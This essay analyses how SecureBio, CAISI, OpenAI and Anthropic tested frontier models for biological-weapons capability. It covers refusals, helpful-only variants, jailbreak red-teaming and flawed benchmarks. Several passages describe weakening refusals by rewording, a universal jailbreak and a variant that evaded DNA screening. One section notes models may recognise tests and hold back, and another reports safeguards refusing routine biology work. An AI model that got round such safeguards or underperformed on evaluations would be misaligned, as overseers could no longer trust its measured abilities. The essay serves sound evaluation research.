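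Three of SecureBio's scientists then talked with the two checkpoints for about 22 hours in total. They judged the models' scientific reasoning strong. The models usually withheld practical details on dangerous topics and gave general direction instead, but they sometimes refused less firmly when given a harmless-sounding reason for the request. SecureBio thought this behaviour would probably limit how much the models could help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit. It had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaking, and said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

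As with Anthropic's warning in 2023, the short testing time does not weaken this conclusion, but it means readers can infer less from what SecureBio did not find.

The scores also apply to checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model, according to OpenAI, which said SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave SecureBio's World-Class Bio score for GPT-5.5 as 59.7%, which is 6.5 points higher than in April. Refusals cannot explain the whole gap, because the April checkpoint would have scored only 58.1% even if it had answered every refused question correctly. OpenAI does not give the cause, which might be later training, a different harness or a change in grading. The later score would have put GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, both of which outscored it on this test in April.

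### What 36 years of laboratory work can show

SecureBio's three testers had PhDs and a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory work in virology and microbiology. Their expertise helped them judge the model's answers. In one conversation, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those of a not-yet-published study, which only someone who knew of the study could have noticed. They also caught the model misreading a paper and defending the mistake until someone pointed it out.

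Getting a model to reveal what it knows takes a different skill. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that most biology experts are not experienced in exploiting models' weaknesses, while most expert red-teamers lack the biological knowledge to judge whether an answer is harmful. It said it pairs the two groups for its most sophisticated red-teaming.

Pairing a biologist with a red-teamer helps because testers have to both obtain a dangerous answer and recognise it to find a dangerous ability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a biologist would recognise 90% of dangerous answers but can obtain only 30% of them. The biologist's sensitivity is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A red-teamer with the opposite strengths has the same sensitivity. If they work together and each does what they are good at, it rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Readers who are given only a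 list of testers' degrees and years in the laboratory can judge how well the testers would recognise dangerous answers, but not how well they could obtain them.

SecureBio described its testers' expertise in biology in detail but not their experience of getting past refusals. They may well have had some, because the organisation had assessed earlier OpenAI models by hand. Still, in the virology specialities of two of the three experts, the models refused so readily that the testers found it difficult to establish how much the models knew. The benchmarks only partly make up for this, because SecureBio kept overtly hazardous material out of its virology test.

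If the three experts shared the time equally, the one whose field prompted fewer refusals had about seven hours for two checkpoints. At the illustrative rate of one discovery per 100 hours, 22 hours of testing would have a sensitivity of 20%, and seven hours 7%. More laboratory experience would not have made much difference. A helpful-only variant might have, and SecureBio had one for its later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

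Credentials also apply only to particular fields. The specialities SecureBio lists are mostly in viruses, immunity and bacteria, so readers have good reason to trust the testers' judgement of an answer about growing viruses, but less reason to trust it on, say, toxins.

### OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings

Most people who read about SecureBio's work probably did so in OpenAI's system card. In the original version, dated 23 April, OpenAI said the tested checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model against giving actionable knowledge and dual-use knowledge (useful for both legitimate research and weapons work). SecureBio itself wrote that the checkpoints regularly steered dangerous questions towards safer answers, "consistent with previous leading OAI models such as GPT-5.4".

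SecureBio's published evidence does not support the word "stronger". The testers saw GPT-5.4 and the later checkpoint redirect requests in similar ways. On BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests whether a model refuses the right requests, the checkpoint refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. SecureBio drew no conclusion from that difference because GPT-5.4 had its content filters on and the checkpoint did not. Neither comparison shows whether the model's trained caution had improved.

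OpenAI corrected the sentence, and by 31 May the web version of the card contained SecureBio's wording, including the phrase "we found". But the update note at the top of the card, dated 24 April, covers only new information about safeguards for software developers who use the model. OpenAI gives no reason for the correction. It may have written its original summary from an earlier draft of SecureBio's report. The error made OpenAI's model look safer, and anyone who had saved or quoted the original card would not have learned of the correction from the note.

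The rest of the summary is fairly faithful. OpenAI repeated the warning about expert planning and the admission that SecureBio had not systematically tested jailbreaks, but it left out that rewording a request could weaken the refusals and that the model sometimes refused and then solved the task anyway. It also omitted the number of testers, their experience and the 22 hours. All of these details are safe to publish, since SecureBio published them.

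The discrepancy became known because SecureBio, which follows its own published principles for assessments, had released a report that readers could compare with the summary. Without that report, readers would have taken "stronger guardrails" to be SecureBio's view.

### One sentence from CAISI

CAISI's verdict on GPT-5.5 also comes from OpenAI's card, but there is no detailed report to compare it with. OpenAI gave CAISI a checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused less often. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to examine whether the models could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, CAISI saw no sign of "a broad increase" in biological abilities that matter for national security compared with the helpful-only variant of GPT-5.

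The card omits how many hours CAISI spent, when it tested, how many testers it had and what they knew. It mentions scenarios but does not otherwise describe the tasks, and it includes nothing about tools, fine-tuning, repeated attempts or grading. CAISI had better access than SecureBio because one of its checkpoints was less likely to refuse, but the public knows far less about what CAISI did with that access.

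With the word "broad", CAISI's published sentence would be accurate whether CAISI found a narrow increase or none. In SecureBio's April tests, GPT-5.5 reached a record level in practical virology but scored below earlier OpenAI models on World-Class Bio. Someone could truthfully summarise those results as "no broad increase", although the improvement was in a field that matters greatly for weapons.

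Suppose that before the verdict a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of a broad increase, a 20% chance of a narrow one and a 70% chance of neither. Suppose also that CAISI would detect a broad increase 80% of the time and would publish the same verdict in all other cases. By Bayes' theorem, the verdict lowers the reader's estimate for a broad increase from 10% to 2.2% but raises the estimate for a narrow one from 20% to 21.7%. The verdict therefore gives no reassurance to anyone who worries mainly about a model that excels at one dangerous step.

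In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi took the SecureBio and CAISI findings together as an upper bound on how much the model could have improved. That is reasonable for a large general improvement, but not for a narrow ability. He made a similar distinction about OpenAI's assessments as a whole, which he thought would have caught a very large jump but might have missed particular dangerous abilities.

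The phrase "relative to" makes the verdict a comparison, so its meaning depends on how dangerous GPT-5 was. OpenAI protects GPT-5.5 with the High-level biological safeguards it had described for GPT-5. A model can therefore show no increase over GPT-5 and still give serious help. SecureBio was worried about how much GPT-5.5 could help experts, while CAISI reported that it had seen no broad growth in such help since GPT-5. Both outside verdicts can be right if the help was already worrying in 2025.

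By comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5, CAISI reduced the risk that a series of small increases would go unreported. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a comparison with only the immediate predecessor could have missed the earlier increases. Wallace and colleagues described this problem for open models.

But the comparison may have been uneven, because "reduced refusals" might mean that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint still refused more often than GPT-5's helpful-only variant. For example, GPT-5 might attempt all 100 tasks in a test and get 50 right. GPT-5.5 might solve 60% of the tasks it attempts but refuse 15, so it would get only 51 right. The testers would see almost no increase, even though the newer model was more capable. CAISI may have corrected for this, and publishing the share of tasks the checkpoint refused would show whether it needed to.

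### Reasons for CAISI to say little

A government has stronger reasons than a company to keep its biological tests secret. Its scenarios may draw on classified knowledge of what hostile groups or states have tried, so describing them could reveal both the intelligence and the attack. If CAISI named a field in which GPT-5.5 had improved, it would be telling malicious users where to try the model. The Frontier Model Forum likewise keeps detailed threat models within trusted networks.

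Publishing an equally short statement every time can also keep an agency from revealing what it found. If CAISI described its tests fully when it found nothing but published nothing otherwise, readers could infer from its silence that it had found something.

These arguments justify withholding the scenarios and detailed results. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of hours, the testers' general background and whether the model had tools. CAISI could also publish those details in the same form for every model, whatever it found, so they would not reveal the result. OpenAI's card contains a precedent from computer security. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, which took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop. Readers can estimate from that figure roughly how much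 effort an attacker would need, without learning the technique.

Governments have also been more open about biology in the past. In November and December 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, covering biology among other subjects. The institutes explained their methods, compared the models with others and warned that the findings were preliminary. Part of the difference is that much of the biology in those reports came from public benchmark questions, which are far less sensitive than national-security scenarios. Still, the reports show that a government institute can publish its methods and doubts along with a verdict.

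OpenAI's documents for the next model, GPT-5.6, contain no fuller statement from CAISI. The model's card names only SecureBio as an outside tester for biology, so readers of the card cannot learn more about CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.

### A score lower than guessing

OpenAI disclosed much more about its own tests. One measures whether a model can tell which of several designed proteins will bind to a target. OpenAI uses this test because it believes an AI system with offensive capabilities would probably need expert knowledge of how a protein's sequence determines its function. In July, OpenAI listed the test among three that help it decide whether a model has reached Critical.

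In each task, the model receives five candidate proteins that scientists designed to bind to the same spot on a target. Experiments showed that exactly one binds. The candidates are at least 85% similar in sequence, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, gives all five a high confidence score. The model also has predicted 3D structures, a computer and a web browser. OpenAI does not tell it how many of the five bind.

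GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on this test, down from 3.46% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had proposed 50% as the threshold for concern and concluded that GPT-5.5 had "minimal capability" to separate the true binders from the others.

A model that guessed at random could do better. OpenAI reports the result as "pass@4", which normally means that a task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. A random guess among the five candidates has a 20% chance of being right. The chance of at least one success in four independent guesses is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, which is above OpenAI's threshold for concern.

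That calculation is unfair to GPT-5.5, because the model had not been told to name just one. A model choosing at random among all 32 possible combinations of the five candidates, including none of them, would give the exact answer 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 12% of the time over four. GPT-5.5's score is about a thirtieth of even that figure.

So a lack of biological knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The model may have refused, run out of time or made errors with its tools. SecureBio saw an earlier checkpoint make simple tool errors, such as submitting a script with the wrong indentation. GPT-5.5 may also have usually named several candidates. That would be a natural response to five proteins with high confidence scores, but it would always be wrong, even if the model could have ranked them well.

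The next table shows how small a change in this habit would be enough. It assumes that a model picks at random when it names a single candidate, and is always wrong otherwise. The last column gives the share of attempts in which the model would have to name just one candidate to get its published score. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with much more computing per question, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version with further training for biological research.

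| Model | Published score | Attempts naming one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.46% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 3.13% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% | 9.8% |

All five scores are therefore equally compatible with models that have no knowledge of binding and differ only in how often they commit to a single answer, and with models that have a fair amount of knowledge but rarely commit. OpenAI did not publish its exact grading rule, but a more lenient rule would make guessing more successful and the low scores even harder to explain.

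The fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. The data cover 492 binding sites, and if there was one task for each, GPT-5.4 solved about 17 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved two. If the models were equally likely to solve a task and the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

A real loss of biological knowledge also seems unlikely. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's general biochemistry test, at 32.3% against 31.0%. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 on life-science data and training it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. On the test where GPT-5.5 had done worse than GPT-5.4, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5.4. The extra training may have taught it something about proteins, or it may have changed how often the model refused or how it phrased its answers.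 The same training made no difference on a test of DNA design.

The most likely explanation is poor elicitation, meaning the test did not get the models to give answers that would reveal what they knew. Withholding the number of binders was reasonable because it stops a model from relying on simple shortcuts. But it also means the test measures both whether the model can rank the candidates and whether it correctly guesses how many bind. OpenAI could separate these by also asking for the single most likely binder, where a model without knowledge would score 20% on one attempt. It could also publish how many candidates the models named and how often they refused, neither of which would help an attacker.

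The threshold has a related weakness. OpenAI chose 50% because errors build up over the steps of a biological project, so one unreliable step can make the whole project fail. That reasoning applies to a single attempt, but the published score allows four. A model needs only a 16% chance of success per attempt to reach 50% over four, which is less than the 20% it would get by naming one candidate at random. A later model could therefore cross the threshold without knowing more biology, by committing to a single answer. In July, after surveying 20 independent experts, OpenAI lowered the threshold to 30%, which corresponds to 8.5% per attempt.

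OpenAI does warn in general terms that its results are a lower bound and that other prompts, fine-tuning or harnesses might reveal more capability. That warning fits this test better than the phrase "minimal capability" does. OpenAI deserves some credit, because outsiders can find the problem only because it described the task in detail. If CAISI's scenarios had a similar flaw, nobody outside the government and OpenAI could have noticed.

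### The three verdicts compared

| | SecureBio | CAISI | OpenAI's protein-binding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Knowledge above expert level; help with experts' planning is a critical concern | No broad increase over the helpful-only GPT-5 | "Minimal capability" |
| Version of GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release checkpoints with content filters off and trained refusals intact | A launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Not stated for this test |
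| Testers and effort | Three PhDs with 36 years of laboratory work, about 22 hours, plus repeated benchmarks | Unnamed government partners; no hours or numbers | Automated, with four attempts counted per task |
| Tasks and tools | Tests, harness and tools described; most questions private | Hypothetical scenarios for biology experts; tools not stated | Task and tools described; grading rule not stated |
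| Refusals | Reported for each benchmark | Not stated | Not stated |
| Main doubt for a reader | What the model knows about the topics it refused, and how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks | Whether there was a narrow increase, and how hard anyone looked | Whether the score measures biological knowledge at all |

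## GPT-5.6 Sol tested with and without its safeguards

In April 2026, SecureBio could not determine GPT-5.5's knowledge of the topics it refused to discuss, because OpenAI had turned off its content filters but not its trained refusals. SecureBio had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's next leading model, which OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June. SecureBio tested one version that refused dangerous requests and one that did not, and the two gave opposite results on one task.

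### The layers that can hide an ability

The outermost safeguards are content filters, which sit outside the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. A developer can turn off the filters and classifiers for a tester without changing the model.

Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so the developer can't switch them off and has to give the tester a helpful-only variant instead.

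The innermost layer of safeguards limits what the model knows. A developer can remove hazardous documents from the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, or try to erase knowledge from a finished model by unlearning. A model treated this way may answer without refusing but get the answer wrong. Testers can count refusals and allow for them, but a wrong answer caused by unlearning looks like any other wrong answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testers might then conclude that the model lacks the knowledge when an attacker could still recover it.

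Test results can differ greatly depending on which layer is active. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that safeguards outside GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of routine biology tasks, while the model itself refused 4% after starting work. In nearly every configuration tested, models and their filters refused routine tasks more often than tasks designed to probe for misuse. LatchBio attributes this to the routine tasks containing more terms such as "pathogen". A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that the refused tasks were the dangerous ones.

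### What "safeguards disabled" can mean

A developer can truthfully describe its safeguards as disabled whether it has turned off only its filters or has also removed the model's refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found this kind of ambiguity in reports on models from 2024. Meta described some of its hacking tests as run "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it refused. Meta's public account of its tests of Llama 3.1 for biological and similar weapons risk was one sentence, which said that it had not detected meaningful uplift. Readers could not tell whether that applied to the model with or without its safeguards.

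SecureBio is more precise. It defines a railfree model as one that has its system-level guardrails disabled and shows no learned refusal behaviour. Its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment covers two main versions:

| Layer | Launch candidate | Railfree variant |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters for biology | Off | Off |
| Activation classifiers | Not mentioned separately | Off, if they count as system-level guardrails |
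| Trained refusals | On | Removed |
| Removed or unlearned knowledge | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row matters because "railfree" describes how readily a model answers, not what was left out of its training data. OpenAI reports in its system card that it filtered some harmful content out of GPT-5.6's training data, but its description of the data does not mention biology. This is a fairly small gap for a closed model, because a user who gets past the refusals will be using a model that lacks the same knowledge as the one tested. It would matter more if someone stole the model and trained it on the missing material.

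### One task, two results

SecureBio had access to several checkpoints during its assessment. It reported results for the one that OpenAI had called representative of the launch model, and for a railfree version of that checkpoint. Because both versions share a checkpoint, later training cannot explain a difference between their results.

The launch candidate and the railfree variant differed most clearly on a DNA synthesis screening task. The launch candidate refused the task, while the railfree variant succeeded on the large majority of attempts and scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. SecureBio added that the method the variant found was already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to use, so the high score does not mean that the model had found an easy route to a weapon.

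If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would have learned that the model refused the task but nothing about whether it could do it. The model would have refused either way, so the result should not change a reader's estimate of its ability. Comparing it with other leading models would not have helped, because those with safeguards also refused the task. Their ability could have risen from one release to the next while every published score stayed at zero.

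The refusal is still good news about the released product, as long as it holds. But it shows only that the model would not do the task when asked, and readers of a short verdict could easily conclude that the model cannot do it.

On ABLE, the protein-design test that GPT-5.5 had often refused, GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed every other model on all the tasks it would attempt, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. The launch candidate's results show strong ability in the individual steps but don't show how well it could plan the project. Refusals can be a worse obstacle for testers who have no variant without safeguards. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a RAND study in which Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, which made their abilities harder to evaluate.

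SecureBio's experts in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics also held their conversations with the railfree variant. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because of weaknesses in its judgement. Because this variant did not refuse, a failure to answer is better evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge than it was in April.

### The effect of a harness

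SecureBio ran its four knowledge tests with and without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding and other long tasks. SecureBio's summary gives rounded scores without Codex for three of the tests. OpenAI's card gives the scores of the "strongest reported configurations" for all four.

| Test | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.6 Sol without Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, strongest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | About 54% | 53.5% |
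| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | About 60% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Not in the summary | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2%, later 59.7% | About 68% | 68.3% |

The strongest scores match the scores without Codex on all three tests that allow a comparison. If OpenAI chose the best configuration for each test, Codex cannot have noticeably improved any of these scores. SecureBio's chart of World-Class Bio results with Codex also shows about 68%.

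This result is very different from Project Naptime's, where a new harness greatly improved a hacking score, probably because the tasks are different. Hacking tools let a model try something, see it fail and try again, but a model answering a question about a failed virology experiment has nothing to try and must rely on what it already knows. So a reader need not worry much if a developer ran these question sets without a harness. Leaving out the harness would ruin a test like ReproBAIT, though, because a model has to run code to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it.

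OpenAI does not specify which version of the model produced each of its four scores, saying only that "either GPT-5.6 Sol or its railfree version" set records on several tests. Reporting the best result is reasonable for judging how dangerous a model could be, but it can mislead readers about how much the model has improved. On ReproBAIT, OpenAI compares 85% for the railfree GPT-5.6 with 82% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 82%, apparently for the launch candidate. The three-point gain may therefore come from removing the refusals or from chance, rather than from progress between the two models.

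### When removing refusals weakens the model

Testers cannot use only the railfree variant, because the training that removes refusals can also weaken a model. Developers cannot always avoid this training. Bowen and colleagues point out that a model "before safeguards" may never have existed, since developers can train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time.

The OpenAI model that McCaslin and colleagues cite as an example appears to be o1, from 2024. Bowen and colleagues praise its system card for giving results both with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards may have scored lower because training damaged it, or it may have done so by chance. Two equally able versions of a model can easily differ by several points on a test with only a few dozen questions.

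Other evidence suggests that the damage can be avoided. Wallace and colleagues saw no damage on general benchmarks when they retrained gpt-oss. Bowen and colleagues found that helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 models refused much less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. GPT-5.6's railfree variant did at least as well as the launch candidate on ReproBAIT. The next helpful-only variant could still be damaged, but a developer can check by giving both versions harmless questions that neither refuses.

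With results from both versions, a reader can also correct for the damage done by the extra training. In an invented test of 100 questions, the launch version refuses 40 and answers 42 of the other 60 correctly. The helpful-only variant answers all 100, and gets 36 of those same 60 right and 20 of the remaining 40. The total scores are 42% and 56%. On the 60 questions that both versions answered, the launch version got 42/36, or about 1.17, times as many right. If the extra training did the same proportional damage everywhere, an undamaged model would have got about 23 of the 40 refused questions right, for a total of 65%. A reader who saw only one version's score would have underestimated the model by at least nine points.

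Using a helpful-only variant also does not prevent a model from recognising a test and adjusting its behaviour. METR (2026), which had both the final checkpoint and a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it was being assessed slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did. A low score from a helpful-only variant could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back, though neither finding shows that GPT-5.6 Sol hid any biological ability.

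### OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6

SecureBio's principles commit it to disclosing which version it used in each test. OpenAI does not specify in its GPT-5.6 card which version it used in its own biology tests. One sentence would have been enough, like the card's statement that OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content "without system-level safeguards".

The tested models sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge has a threshold of 80%, and OpenAI reports each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal or evasive answer counted as correct. GPT-5.4 scored 65% the first way and 83.8% the second, so it had declined to answer about 11 of the 60 questions fully. It answered almost exactly 80% of the rest correctly. The measured score alone would have put the model well below the threshold, but the refusals left it unclear whether the model's knowledge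 reached the threshold. A helpful-only variant would have answered the missing questions and probably shown whether it did.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing scores with and without safeguards, but it did not do so for the other tests. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, lower than GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI suggests that the test may have reached its useful limit or that the difference may be noise. A higher refusal rate could also have lowered the score, and a count of refusals would show whether it did.

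The omission matters most for OpenAI's verdict that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached Critical. That verdict is a null result based partly on three design tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the thresholds, and OpenAI gives no refusal counts for any of them. Sol may well have attempted every task, since designing a protein or a stretch of DNA is ordinary work in biotechnology, but readers need the counts because LatchBio found that models often refuse ordinary biology work. The counts matter less for the High level, because OpenAI already treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High and a few successes hidden by refusals would not change that.

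### The proposal to report both

Bowen and colleagues want developers to test every leading model before and after they apply its safeguards, and to report both results. They also want evidence of how hard the safeguards are to get around. The two main results give four combinations:

| | Model reliably refuses | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
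| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe on the developer's servers, but not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They illustrated this with chemistry questions and four models from 2024. Outsiders had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice questions that sounded harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote some of these as openly dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on ability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Testing ability alone would not have revealed this difference. If only refusals had been tested, o1 would have looked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused about as often but scored only 55% and 45% on ability.

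The verdicts depend heavily on the danger threshold. At 60%, o1 and GPT-4o count as dangerous, but at 80% none of the four does. Two results are better than one, but developers still need to state their thresholds.

The published testing of GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to meeting the proposal, although readers have to combine documents from two organisations. SecureBio measured the model's ability using the railfree variant. After the limited release, it also ran its refusal test, BioTIER, on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI reports that it tested the strength of the safeguards with an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

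Together these results are less reassuring than the outright refusal on the screening task. They also don't fit the four combinations well, because a model that refuses two thirds of high-risk prompts neither refuses reliably nor usually complies. BioTIER measures refusals on single prompts, whereas OpenAI argues that an attacker needs a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards can break the chain at several points. That is plausible, but an attacker can also rephrase a refused request, so a 66% refusal rate is weaker protection than it sounds.

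### Objections to reporting both

Bowen and colleagues argue that the refusal rate matters even if a model without safeguards cannot do anything dangerous, because it shows whether the developer's safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. They are replying to the objection that a single good argument for safety should be enough. Their reply gives the developer a good reason to run the second test, but it adds little for a reader who only wants to know whether today's model is dangerous. A better reason for that reader to see both results is that helpful-only variants may be weak.

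Another objection is that someone might steal or misuse a helpful-only variant. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk. A thief who has the released model's weights can usually train away its refusals, so theft of the variant adds less danger than it might seem to. Outside testers' accounts are probably the larger concern, because someone who got hold of one could question the variant without knowing how to train models.

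Publishing the gap between the two versions could also show attackers where a jailbreak would be most useful, because it reveals that the model refuses a task but does it very well once the refusals are removed. SecureBio evidently judged this risk acceptable for the screening task. Where the risk is not acceptable, Bowen and colleagues would let the developer publish only whether each version crossed a threshold and give the full results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. Even then, the developer could state which safeguard layers were active during each test without helping an attacker.

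## Anthropic's verdicts on novel weapons, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards describe its biological testing in much more detail than its 2023 announcement did. Its models now do well on most of the tests for which it publishes a benchmark, but Anthropic still judges them below its threshold for novel weapons. That verdict therefore depends mainly on experts' assessments of the models' scientific judgement, and readers cannot check those assessments.

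### Claude Opus 4 and a risk Anthropic could not rule out

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran one of its written trials on acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, gave them up to two days, and had the consultancy Deloitte grade their plans. The institute's comparison of seven developers lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

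People who had Opus 4 without its safeguards did much better than those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model also covers nine other sets of biological tests, but none met more than 11 of the 23 STREAM criteria that graders counted.

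A trial with groups this small can reliably detect only large effects. With nine people in each group, it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference only if the group averages differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If they differ by half a standard deviation, the chance is about one in six. Opus 4's effect was apparently large enough to detect.

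Anthropic's wording also made the trial's sensitivity less important. If a developer cannot rule out a danger and adds safeguards, it may spend money and annoy users over a model that is harmless. Readers have more reason to ask how a developer could have missed a danger when it declares a threshold "not crossed", because a mistake may then leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

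### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

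Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public and has filters that block much biology research, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities. It judges that the model does not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and puts the model near the threshold. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and may now be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

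These statements are compatible only because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic changed it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes to its safety policy since its previous risk report, and the June card already uses the new wording. If the old test required only that a model could "significantly help", Mythos 5 as Anthropic describes it would seem to meet that test.

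The new wording is defensible, because any good research assistant significantly helps a team of scientists, and a developer cannot use a threshold that every capable model crosses to identify which models need extra protection. But the change makes verdicts from different dates hard to compare. Someone who read "CB-2 not crossed" in two successive cards might think the danger had stayed below the same threshold, when Anthropic had changed it.

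The verdict also mattered less because Anthropic acted as if the danger were partly real. It gave Fable 5 new filters for advanced biology that send blocked requests to a weaker Claude model, and it set up an access programme for vetted researchers. It admits that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It rates the resulting risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

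### How Anthropic tested Mythos 5

Anthropic ran three exercises with teams or individuals, as well as red-teaming by its own panel of experts and one from Deloitte:

- In the catastrophic scenario trial, five teams each combined a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of language models.
- In the chemical trial, ten PhD chemists worked alone on novel agents, seven with the model and three with only the internet.
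- In the crop disease exercise, six PhD biologists each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered disease.

Anthropic gives no hours for the first two exercises and no headcount or hours for the red-teaming panels. It does disclose that the red-teamers, the participants in the uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests used an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint. The crop exercise and the automated CB-2 tests used the final model because they involved nothing it was likely to refuse. Participants generally had web search, research tools and a setting that lets the model reason at length before answering. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only checkpoint with the final model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

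In the catastrophic scenario trial, teams reported moderate to high help at most steps, but every plan was found to have critical gaps. This is the closest thing in the card to a direct null result on CB-2, but the trial had only five teams. If 20% of such teams could produce a plan without critical gaps, all five would still fail about a third of the time. At the usual 95% level, the result is compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. Anthropic also doesn't describe a group that did the same exercise without the model, so readers cannot tell how much of the teams' progress was due to it.

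In the card's biology section, Anthropic leaves out the agents the teams chose, their plans and their scores, without marking any redactions. The agents and plans are plainly hazardous, but average scores on the uplift rubric are much less so, and they would have shown whether the experts thought the model fell slightly or far short of a specialist.

### High scores and a negative verdict

Mythos 5 scored 56% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, where experts average 22.1%. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Two earlier Claude models scored higher on the task where Mythos 5 got 0.77. Anthropic attributes that score to shorter answers, which often skip small steps that the grading rubric rewards. Asking for more detail might have raised it above 0.80. On a task about evading the screening of DNA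 orders, the model produced viable designs for two of ten targets, but even the lower level of concern requires all ten.

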